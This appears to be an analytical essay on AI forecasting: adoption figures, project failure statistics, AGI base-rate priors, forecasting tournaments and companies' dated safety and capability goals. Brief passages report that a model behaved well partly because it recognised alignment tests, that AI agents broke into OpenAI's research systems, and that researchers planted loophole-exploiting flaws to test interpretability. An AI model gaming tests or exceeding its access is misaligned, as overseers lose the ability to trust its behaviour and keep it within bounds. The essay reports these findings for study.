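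Workers who use generative AI usually don't use it much. If users work average hours, the August 2026 figures imply that they use it for about 13% of their working time, or five hours in a 40-hour week, and save about two hours. Kemp's *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4* reports a Gallup poll from late 2025 in which 12% of employees used AI every day and 49% never did. Bick and colleagues' survey also found 12% using generative AI daily. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) calls adoption widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use generative AI, but the share reaches half in only 40% of occupations and for fewer than 3% of job tasks.

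Asking firms what they plan may be a good way to forecast AI use over the next few months. TechInformed describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that compared firms' plans with what happened. In the third quarter of 2023, firms' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. Allen found that plans from the start of 2025 were also about right. These plans are inside views, and they have been accurate recently, probably because a firm that expects to use AI in six months has often already chosen the product.

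### Will diffusion take decades?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, however quickly the models improve. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Organisations can change only so fast, and where mistakes are dangerous they also have to test each use and satisfy regulators. Electrification is one of their main examples. They also found the early surveys unconvincing. Bick and colleagues reported that 40% of adults used generative AI in 2024, but this amounted to between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours, and the comparison with personal computers did not account for how much people used each technology or what it cost.

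The best reply is that offices adopting AI don't face the worst obstacle in David's account, which was having to scrap a working factory. They do have software and procedures that fit the old way of working, but AI, unlike an electric motor, can help to replace what stands in its way. For example, an AI system that writes code can build its own connection to a company's old database. Workers can also start using AI before their employers adopt it. Allen cites early surveys in which many employees used generative AI at work without management's knowledge or approval. If established firms are too slow, new ones can start without the old procedures, and Allen cites research that found a jump in the number of new AI-related businesses in 2023.

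This reply is a good reason to expect a shorter delay than 36 years, but the history of the personal computer weakens it. Personal computers spread through offices quickly but for years changed little about how the offices worked. David describes companies that used them as terminals for their old mainframes, which is close to what factory owners did when they attached a motor to the old shafts. Personal computers were easy to adopt because people could buy one and use it at their own desk without anyone else having to change anything. Chatbots have the same advantage, and the survey found wide but shallow use, as one would expect if most companies have adopted them but not yet changed how they work.

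The fast and slow classes therefore suit different forecasts. A forecast of how many people will use a new AI product should start from smartphones and personal computers, and might assume even faster adoption. Electrification is the better starting point for forecasting when most insurers will have rebuilt their claims departments around AI, with some years taken off because the equipment is cheap and already in place. How many years to take off depends largely on how much of the reorganisation AI can do itself. Writing software seems easy to hand over, but persuading a regulator or deciding who is liable for a wrongly refused claim will probably take as long as it does now.

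The share of work hours involving generative AI has reached 5.3%, above the range Narayanan and Kapoor cited. Their argument could still hold, since they expected use to grow, but it would be hard to defend if the share reached 30% or 40% within a few years and productivity rose with it.

### The 80% and 95% failure rates

Two other statistics appear to support the sceptics: that 80% of AI projects fail, and that 95% of generative AI pilots do. People usually attribute the first to the research organisation RAND and the second to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). If either were a sound base rate, it would be very useful to a company deciding whether to pay for a project.

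The 80% failure rate appears at the start of *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects and How They Can Succeed* (2024), a RAND report by James Ryseff, Brandon De Bruhl and Sydne Newberry, which attributes it to "some estimates" from elsewhere. The researchers interviewed 65 experienced data scientists and engineers about why projects fail. They did not sample projects, and they largely let interviewees define failure. Interviews like these can show which problems are common among failures, but calculating a failure rate also requires counting successes. The report adds that the rate is twice that of other IT projects, which implies about 40% for those. That is close to the share of IT projects that exceed their budgets, but a project can go over budget and still work.

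The 95% comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Aditya Challapally and colleagues at MIT's Project NANDA. They interviewed people from 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects. Their main result follows organisations through three stages:

| Type of tool | Investigated it | Ran a pilot | Implemented it successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
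| General-purpose chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Tools for a specific task | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 95% covers every organisation outside the bottom right-hand cell, including the 80% that never ran a pilot. Among the organisations that piloted task-specific tools, a quarter succeeded (5% out of 20%), so the failure rate was 75%. For general-purpose chatbots it was 20%, so the same table could have supported a headline that four out of five chatbot pilots succeed.

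The standard for success is also demanding. An organisation counted as successful with a task-specific tool only if users or executives had noticed a marked or lasting effect on productivity or profit, and the researchers assessed returns six months after the pilot. Most factories that installed a motor in the 1890s would have failed that test. Project NANDA also develops infrastructure for AI agents, and the report recommends agents that learn from their users, so Project NANDA had some reason to describe existing tools as inadequate.

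Even the corrected 75% rests on very few cases. If the table came from the 52 organisations in the interviews, about ten had piloted a task-specific tool and two or three of those had succeeded. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from 7% to 65%. The organisations were also not a random sample.

RAND's figure can't be used as a base rate. The NANDA table is weak evidence that most custom tools don't produce visible returns within months. A company might consider that before promising investors quick savings. Neither source is evidence about whether AI projects eventually work. Finding that out would require a list of projects drawn up when they started, a fixed definition of success, and a check on every project several years later.

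### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would read medical images better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Training a radiologist takes many years, so hospitals that took the advice would have started running short of them in the early 2020s.

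Software for reading scans did spread, and by 2025 American regulators had authorised hundreds of AI products for radiology, far more than for any other branch of medicine. But demand for radiologists grew as well. Deena Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places that year. Steve Lohr of the *New York Times* found in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (2025) that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group that uses many of these products, had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

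A forecaster in 2016 could have looked at an earlier generation of the same technology. In 1998, American regulators approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and within about ten years clinics were using it for most screening mammograms, with a radiologist still reading each one. A forecast based on this precedent would have correctly predicted that radiologists would keep their jobs, though perhaps for the wrong reason. A large study by Constance Lehman and colleagues in 2015 found that the software did not make diagnoses more accurate, so its failure to replace radiologists is weak evidence about the effect of a product that works.

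There was already a better reason for doubt, which was that Hinton had forecast how software would perform on one task and treated this as a forecast about the whole job. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They also supervise scans, talk to patients and advise other doctors. If software halved the time it takes to read an image, the total work per scan would fall by 18%. Hospitals would then need the same number of radiologists if they ordered 22% more scans (1 ÷ 0.82), which is quite possible when scans become faster and cheaper.

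The calculation changes if hospitals let software report some scans without a radiologist. Those scans would take almost none of a radiologist's time, and no realistic growth in their number would make up for the lost work. Hospitals would need regulators to approve the practice, insurers to pay for it and somebody to accept liability for mistakes, so when it happens depends on much more than how well the software reads an image.

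## Forecasts of human-level AI drawn from base rates

Hinton's forecast was about software for a single task. Other forecasters have tried to date artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person can, for no more money than the person would cost. Nobody has built AGI, so there are no completed cases to count. In 2021 Tom Davidson still tried to forecast it from base rates, in a report for the funder Open Philanthropy called *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Since then this person has learned only how many people worked in the field each year, how much computing power they used, and that they have not produced AGI. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI arriving by the end of 2036.

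### Davidson's method

Davidson treats each year of research as a trial that either produces AGI or fails. Every trial has the same chance of success, but the forecaster doesn't know what that chance is and has to estimate it. The estimate depends on four choices:

1. What counts as a trial. In the simplest version it is a calendar year.
2. The start date, before which failures don't count. Davidson mostly uses 1956.
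3. The first-trial probability, which is the chance that the first year of research succeeds. Call it 1/N.
4. The number of virtual successes, which controls how quickly the forecaster loses confidence as the failures add up.

Virtual successes and failures are imaginary results that represent what the forecaster believed before the research began. With one virtual success and N − 1 virtual failures, the chance of success in the first year is 1/N. Each failed year adds one to the denominator, so after k failed years the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N + k).

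To look further ahead, the forecaster multiplies together the chances that each of the next m years fails:

(N + k − 1)/(N + k) × (N + k)/(N + k + 1) × … × (N + k + m − 2)/(N + k + m − 1)

Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves (N + k − 1)/(N + k + m − 1). The chance of AGI within m years is therefore m/(N + k + m − 1).

By the end of 2020, the field had gone 64 years without achieving human-level AI, and 16 years remained until the end of 2036. Davidson's preferred value for N is 300, which gives a probability of 16/(300 + 64 + 15) = 16/379, or 4.2%, of achieving it in those 16 years.

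Setting N to 2 gives an older formula, the rule of succession. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised it for someone who knows nothing about the sun except that it has risen every day so far. For AGI by 2036, it gives 16/81, or about 20%. But it implies that in 1956 researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. The result also depends on the length of a trial, since monthly rather than yearly trials would raise the ten-year figure to 99%. Davidson rejected the rule because people already knew before AI research began that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

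When N is 300, the 64 years without AGI barely change the forecast. At the start of 1957, the chance of AGI within 16 years would have been 16/315, or 5.1%, and after 64 years of failure it was still 4.2%. The choice of start date and number of virtual successes also has little effect. Counting failures from 2000 gives 4.8%, and using half a virtual success, which makes every failure count double, gives 3.6%. The forecast depends almost entirely on N, and an N of 300 is already quite pessimistic, because it implies that someone in 1956 should have given AGI only an even chance of arriving by 2255.

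### The four classes behind N

Davidson used four reference classes to choose N. The chances of AGI by 2036 below come from the formula above.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 | Davidson's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build | 1/300, or 1/50 if optimistic | 4%, or 12% | Most informative |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% | Somewhat informative |
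| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 9% | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6% | Least informative |

For the class of ambitious technologies, Davidson listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Without adjustment, that median gives a first-trial probability of 1/76 and a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. But the list leaves out fields that failed, the same problem as with Fink and colleagues' list of technologies that spread. Davidson allowed for this by cutting the first-trial probability to 1/300, a guess that gives a field a 25% chance of success within a century.

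The class of transformative technologies has only two members. The mathematical conjectures have the best data, from the research group AI Impacts, but Davidson trusted that class least because he doubted that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI. He called all four arguments "fairly weak" and thought a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three in either direction. An N of 100 gives 8.9%, and an N of 1,000 gives 1.5%.

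### Counting researchers or computing power

A calendar year is an odd unit of effort, because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore also defined a trial in two other ways: a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent working on AI, and a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to train an AI system.

He set up the researcher version to match the calendar version if the number of AI researchers grew by 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930. But he estimated that the number was growing by about 11% a year. This fits more trials into each year and raises his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%.

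Computing power was growing even faster, because chips were getting cheaper while companies spent more on them, and the version based on computing power gives 15%. That figure averages two estimates, about 11% if the largest training run by 2036 costs $100 million and about 20% if it costs $100 billion. Davidson called the lower sum conservative, and it was, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than that.

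Davidson gave the three kinds of trial equal initial weight, assigned a 10% chance to AGI being impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. The 2036 estimate fell to 1% with more cautious choices and rose to 18% with more aggressive ones.

The 4.2% forecast assumes a constant chance of AGI, although AGI was far less likely in 1957 than in 2020. Correcting this flaw raises the forecast only slightly. Davidson supposed that AGI needs several independent breakthroughs, which makes early success much less likely. If the chance of success within a century stays the same, success in later years must then be more likely. The forecast rises to 5.4% with two breakthroughs and 6.9% with a hundred.

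The method's more serious limitation is that it ignores how good AI systems are. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central forecast for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. The drop would be the same whether AI had made no progress or had learned to do most office work. Davidson acknowledged this and meant the result as a starting point to revise in light of such evidence, so quoting the 8% as a finished forecast leaves out that revision.

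### The argument over "outside view"

Davidson described his approach as an outside view, and Epoch AI used the same label in its comparison of several models that forecast the arrival of AGI or similarly powerful AI. The models it called outside views generally gave later dates. Davidson's median falls after 2100, whereas a model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, based on the computing power of the human brain and of evolution, has a median of 2052. Whether the label fits these models matters because readers may infer from it that they share the track record of reference class forecasting.

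The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about such forecasts in 2008 on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias. Hanson treated AI as the next in a series of jumps in economic growth. By his estimates, farming had made the economy double about 250 times as fast as before, and industry had made it double 60 times as fast again, or every 15 years. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Yudkowsky replied that the outside view works when the new case is of the same kind as the old ones, such as the next essay by a student who always finishes the day before the deadline. He thought farming and industry resembled AI only on the surface, and that forecasters had to reason about what causes growth.

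Yudkowsky seems right that two jumps are not much of a reference class, but the problem is just as bad for anyone who prefers a different comparison. Someone who sees AI as an ordinary technology can cite electricity, someone who sees it as a new intelligent species can cite what humans did to other apes, and a sceptic can cite the long record of failed prophecies about the end of the world. Critics call this "reference class tennis", because each side answers with a class that supports what it already believed and there is no agreed way to settle the dispute. Davidson reduced this problem by using four classes and rating each one, though he still chose the classes and the ratings himself.

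In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo proposed that people stop using the terms "outside view" and "inside view" and instead name the method they mean, such as a reference class, an analogy or a trend. One reason was that he had heard people describe Cotra's model as both. He had also heard someone argue that forecasters must rely on the outside view for AGI because nobody has seen it arrive. He thought this was backwards, because an outside view needs a record of past arrivals. One reviewer considered a permanent ban too strong and suggested just asking people what they mean. Kokotajlo called that version "very sensible" but stood by his own. Either would help in judging the forecasts that follow, because using a bad base rate is a different mistake from using a bad trend.

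### Early scores

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts and amateurs gave similar answers, and the predictions that had already failed looked much like those that were still open.

All the failed predictions were too early, because a prediction can't turn out too late until AGI exists. For example, we can't yet know whether a prediction of 2200 is too late. The study is therefore good evidence that experts had no special insight into the date, but much weaker evidence that they are generally too optimistic.

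Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to judge. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems for comparing AI models, so a forecast of the best score on a given date can be checked against the actual score. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament on AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored the 69 questions, out of 111, that had clear answers by then. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though chance could explain that. Across all the questions, the errors cancelled out and left no overall bias.

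This could mean that AI improves faster than people expect while its effects on the world lag behind. Prieto doubted that the questions could show this. The question on computing power was mostly about supercomputers that researchers use for simulations, and the number of papers over six months depends heavily on conference deadlines.

In mid-2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest to forecast AI performance on two benchmarks. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters predicted that by June 2022 the best model would score 12.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3%. Steinhardt made his own forecasts in a second contest, for 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that his forecasts and those of Metaculus were the best calibrated, while superforecasters,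 people with an unusually good record on geopolitical questions, again underestimated progress.

### The mathematics olympiad

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts were asked similar questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, scored the forecasts on the 38 questions that had come due. Four were about AI benchmarks or competitions, and the table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

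| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four, the superforecasters by more. Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano had bet on the olympiad in the same year. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Yudkowsky gave a gold medal by 2025 a probability of at least 16%, and Christiano gave it less than 8%. Yudkowsky was closer, but even he thought it unlikely. Several AI systems reached the gold standard in 2025. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) notes that about half of them wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so gold did not require software that checks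 each step of a proof.

The tournament's forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast was that devices would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the devices removed only 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Both technologies depend on financing and building new plants, so the forecasts were too optimistic, like the plans for the projects that overran in Flyvbjerg's records.

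The superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individually, they did no better than a formula that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. These formulas were hard to beat because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. On the benchmark questions, however, a forecast of no change would have done very badly.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

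Forecasts for 2025 alone were much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers in a survey with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and AI scored 40.7%. The forecasts were also about right on a test of AI research tasks, but they were about 13 points too low on a test of simple computer use and 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills.

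Forecasts with longer timelines again fell behind actual progress. Since mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public. Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, scored his own forecasts and other people's in October 2026. The table combines figures from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Task length is the time a skilled person would need for the longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, as measured by the evaluation group METR.

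| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

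Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most of the panel's, so the typical member missed by more. The revenue figure is evidence that forecasters underestimate more than test scores. But Todd reports that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. He also chose which forecasts to score after seeing the results, and he had argued in 2025 that AGI could well arrive by 2030. Someone less invested in that view might have picked a more balanced list.

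The forecast that was off by the most years was probably the one about unsolved mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. The seven Millennium problems are among the most famous in mathematics, and each carries a $1 million prize. Todd reports that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of them, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Confirming the result could take several years, but if it holds, it came about 28 years before the median date.

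Other forecasts were closer but also look too late. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. In June 2026, three months before the apparent solution, the median forecast in Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was still December 2035. Only 17 people had answered that question, and it also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, which takes time.

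### Base rates or neglected trends?

The Millennium problems are probably the clearest case in which a base rate would have misled. The interviewer in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* mentions the natural one, which is that mathematicians have solved one of the seven. A forecaster could have turned this into a probability in mid-2025:

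1. The problems date from 2000. One took about three years to solve, and the other six had been open for 25 years each, which makes 3 + 150 = 153 problem-years.
2. One success in 153 problem-years is a rate of about 0.65% a year for each problem. This is close to the 1 in 170 that Davidson used for notable conjectures.
3. Six open problems over the two and a half years to the end of 2027 make 15 problem-years, so the chance of at least one solution is 1 − (1 − 1/153)¹⁵, or about 9%.

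That is the chance of a solution by anyone, so the chance of one by AI should have been lower. Todd put it at 7% by the end of 2027. The calculation is sound, but the rate describes human mathematicians working without much help. It could not change until AI had started solving such problems, and by then the forecast was no longer needed.

Base rates explain much less about the benchmark forecasts. Superforecasters, who are known for starting from base rates, missed by more than the experts did, but that may be because they knew less about AI. It is also unclear whether extrapolating a trend would have made the 2021 forecasts more accurate. MATH was a few months old, the best published score was 6.9%, and a forecast of 12.7% already implied that the score would nearly double within a year.

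By 2026 the forecasters had trends to follow, and they seem to have followed a slow one. When the panel's survey opened in April, the longest task length at 80% success was 1.5 hours. Reaching 3.4 hours by the end of December would require doubling about every seven months. METR had found in 2025 that task lengths (measured at 50% success) had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every four months since 2024. At the faster rate, 1.5 hours would grow to more than six by the end of the year, close to Todd's forecast of six. He says his forecasts of benchmark scores were wrong because he was unsure whether the recent speed-up would last, so he put them halfway between the slow and fast trends.

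Choosing a trend is much like choosing a reference class. A longer trend has more data behind it, while a recent one may fit the present better, and the data alone don't determine which to extend. A forecaster also has to decide what kind of growth to expect. Todd had not appreciated that a doubling from 2% to 4% on a hard benchmark can represent as much progress as a doubling from 10% to 20%, so a score that has barely moved may be about to climb steeply.

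By 2025, earlier benchmarks offered a better reference class for forecasting progress on new ones. The best score on MATH had risen from 6.9% to about 70% in a little over two years, and scores on other benchmarks had followed a similar path. Someone who expected FrontierMath to behave like MATH would have been roughly right, since its best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 94% less than two years later. That ordinary base-rate forecast would have been better than most of those above. To be reliable, it would need a full list of benchmarks, because people remember the ones that AI solved quickly.

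No such list exists for AGI, and current forecasts are very far apart. In spring 2026 the panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected that agreement by 2050 if it happens. The median superforecaster said 2047. Under the panel's demanding definition, a system on the market must beat a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

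In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace a company's entire staff of AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, a co-author, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group changed its forecast after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI.

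The two forecasts are for different events, and an AI that can replace AI researchers might still be years from beating professionals in every office job. The panel's predicted dates were too late for most of the tests scored so far, which is a reason to expect new capabilities earlier than the panel does. The scored forecasts are weak support for any particular year, because nearly all of them are about benchmarks, which have a fixed list of questions and a correct answer to each. Most occupations have neither.

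## Dated goals set by AI companies for safety and for capability

Unlike most forecasters, an AI company that sets a date for its own research can also change the result, by giving the project staff and chips or taking them away. In 2023, OpenAI set a four-year deadline for solving a safety problem, but it disbanded the safety team within a year. In 2025, it set an eleven-month deadline for automating research and met it. Its competitor Anthropic has set a safety goal of understanding what goes on inside AI models by 2027.

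### Superalignment

OpenAI formed its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. According to *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the goal was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", using 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had already secured. Superintelligence alignment means getting AI systems much smarter than any human to follow human intent. OpenAI added in a footnote that a solution had to include evidence and arguments that convinced machine learning and safety researchers, so the company could not declare success on its own.

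The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, run it on a very large scale, and have it work out how to align more capable systems. Filan (2023), in *24*, an episode of a podcast on AI safety, asked Leike what progress would put the team on schedule. Leike's answer comes to this:

| Date | Planned progress |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | The team knows which techniques could align the automated researcher, and most of the remaining work is engineering |
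| Mid-2026 | The automated researcher is mostly finished |
| Mid-2027 | The core problems of aligning superintelligence are solved |

Leike said that if AI progress slowed and no model was good enough to do alignment research, the team would need longer, but the problem would also be less urgent. Anyone scoring the goal in 2027 would therefore have had to decide whether a late result counted as a failure.

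The team did not last long enough to reach any of these dates. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, ten months after the announcement, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved them to other jobs in the company. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported, citing half a dozen sources, that the team's share of the quarterly budget never came close to 20% and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

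The promise was also vague. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. On the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it disbanded the team. The promise would also have become easier to keep as OpenAI added chips, because the 20% applied only to those it owned or had ordered by July 2023. If its computing power had doubled every year (a hypothetical rate), that 20% would have shrunk to 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three.

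The four years end in July 2027, and OpenAI will almost certainly miss the goal. It wrote in September 2026 that it did not yet know how to safely reach an aligned AI that fully improves itself.

### The research intern

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the company's goal of building an automated researcher. In a follow-up post, reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025), he gave September 2026 as the date for an automated research intern running on hundreds of thousands of chips, and March 2028 for a "true" automated researcher. He added, "We may totally fail at this goal."

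OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met the first date. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This standard predates the result, since Heaven (2026) had already mentioned tasks of a few days in March, in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*. But it is lower than the word "intern" suggests, because a human intern at a research laboratory often spends a whole summer on one project. On the livestream, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had cautioned that the system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

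OpenAI published these internal figures with the announcement:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Median researcher's use of coding agents, at customer prices | Over $600 a day |
| The same for a researcher at the 90th percentile | Over $7,000 a day |
| Work by agents for each workday of human labour | 3.1 eight-hour days, up from less than one before June |
| Successful tasks of 4–8 hours in which a person had to step in | More than half |

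The first three rows measure how much OpenAI's staff use agents, not what the agents achieve. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 days show how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The last row is closer to the definition. An agent that needs help can still be working "under human direction", but a task of four to eight hours is much shorter than one of a few days. OpenAI also did not say what success rate an intern needs. It used an AI classifier to judge which tasks had succeeded and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Leaving them out would make the agents look better if their failures are harder to recognise than their successes.

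The claim is still believable. As measured by the classifier, success rates generally rose from January to July on both hard and easy tasks. In July the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information that GPT-5.6, then the company's newest model, would be a better choice than a human research intern for most tasks. OpenAI also met the date despite stopping part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, after it discovered in late July that AI agents had broken into its research systems.

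The result fits a prediction Leike made to Filan in 2023. Leike divided alignment research into ordinary machine learning engineering, such as writing and running experiments, and the more confusing work of deciding which experiments would help. He expected the field in general to automate the engineering, which would leave his team to automate the rest. In August 2026 OpenAI's agents mostly wrote code, monitored training runs and solved technical problems, and high-level planning was still a minimal part of their output. OpenAI had automated much of the engineering roughly on the schedule Leike hoped for, but it no longer had the team meant to automate the other work.

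### Interpretability by 2027

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a model does by examining its internal workings. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet there that within five to ten years interpretability would be a dependable way, like an MRI scan, to diagnose even very advanced AI. The 2027 goal was presumably less ambitious, but Amodei did not specify the difference.

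The goal's wording is ambiguous. "By 2027" could mean before the year starts, which gave Anthropic 20 months, or before it ends, which gave it 32. "Most" is harder to settle, because nobody can calculate what share of a model's problems a method detects without knowing how many there are. Researchers can get around this by planting problems themselves. Amodei described an exercise in which one Anthropic team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. If researchers planted 100 flaws and found 60, they would have detected most of them, but flaws that arise by accident may be harder to find than the ones people think to plant.

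Much of Amodei's optimism came from a tool called a sparse autoencoder. According to him, a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, its basic computing units, so most neurons respond to a mix of concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to express the model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept that a person can recognise. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one of its models, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more.

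Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had meanwhile tested whether these features were useful for detecting users who want a model to help them do harm. In work reported in 2025, they compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe, a much simpler classifier that learns from labelled examples which direction in the model's internal activity goes with harmful requests. The final test used 3,850 prompts, some disguised with tricks that had not appeared in training.

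The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new tricks. A classifier based on a single feature could not fit the training examples. One based on about 20 features fitted them but did clearly worse than the probe on the new prompts, and extra training on chat data closed only about half the gap. The features did help the team notice accidental formatting differences between its harmful and harmless prompts. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could spot poor data about as well.

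These tests show that sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler tools at particular tasks, but they can't show whether the autoencoders find the right concepts, because nobody has a list of those concepts for a real model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by building artificial data from features they had chosen themselves, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

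Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders and by the end of 2025 had given up its larger aim of fully reverse-engineering neural networks. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team was disappointed with progress in this kind of work, including its own, and now preferred problems where it could measure success on a concrete task. The team did not rule out that the larger aim could succeed with more time.

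Its main example of the new approach was a success at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's alignment tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. Researchers found a direction in its internal activity that corresponded to this recognition, and when they subtracted it, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

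The tests count against one method, but a company could still detect most problems with linear probes and other simple tools, without understanding much about how the model works. If Anthropic did that, a forecaster who scored Amodei's goal as worded would count it as met, even though Anthropic would be well short of the MRI scan in the essay. The meaning of "self-driving car" narrowed in a similar way.

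### Anthropic's goals for 2026

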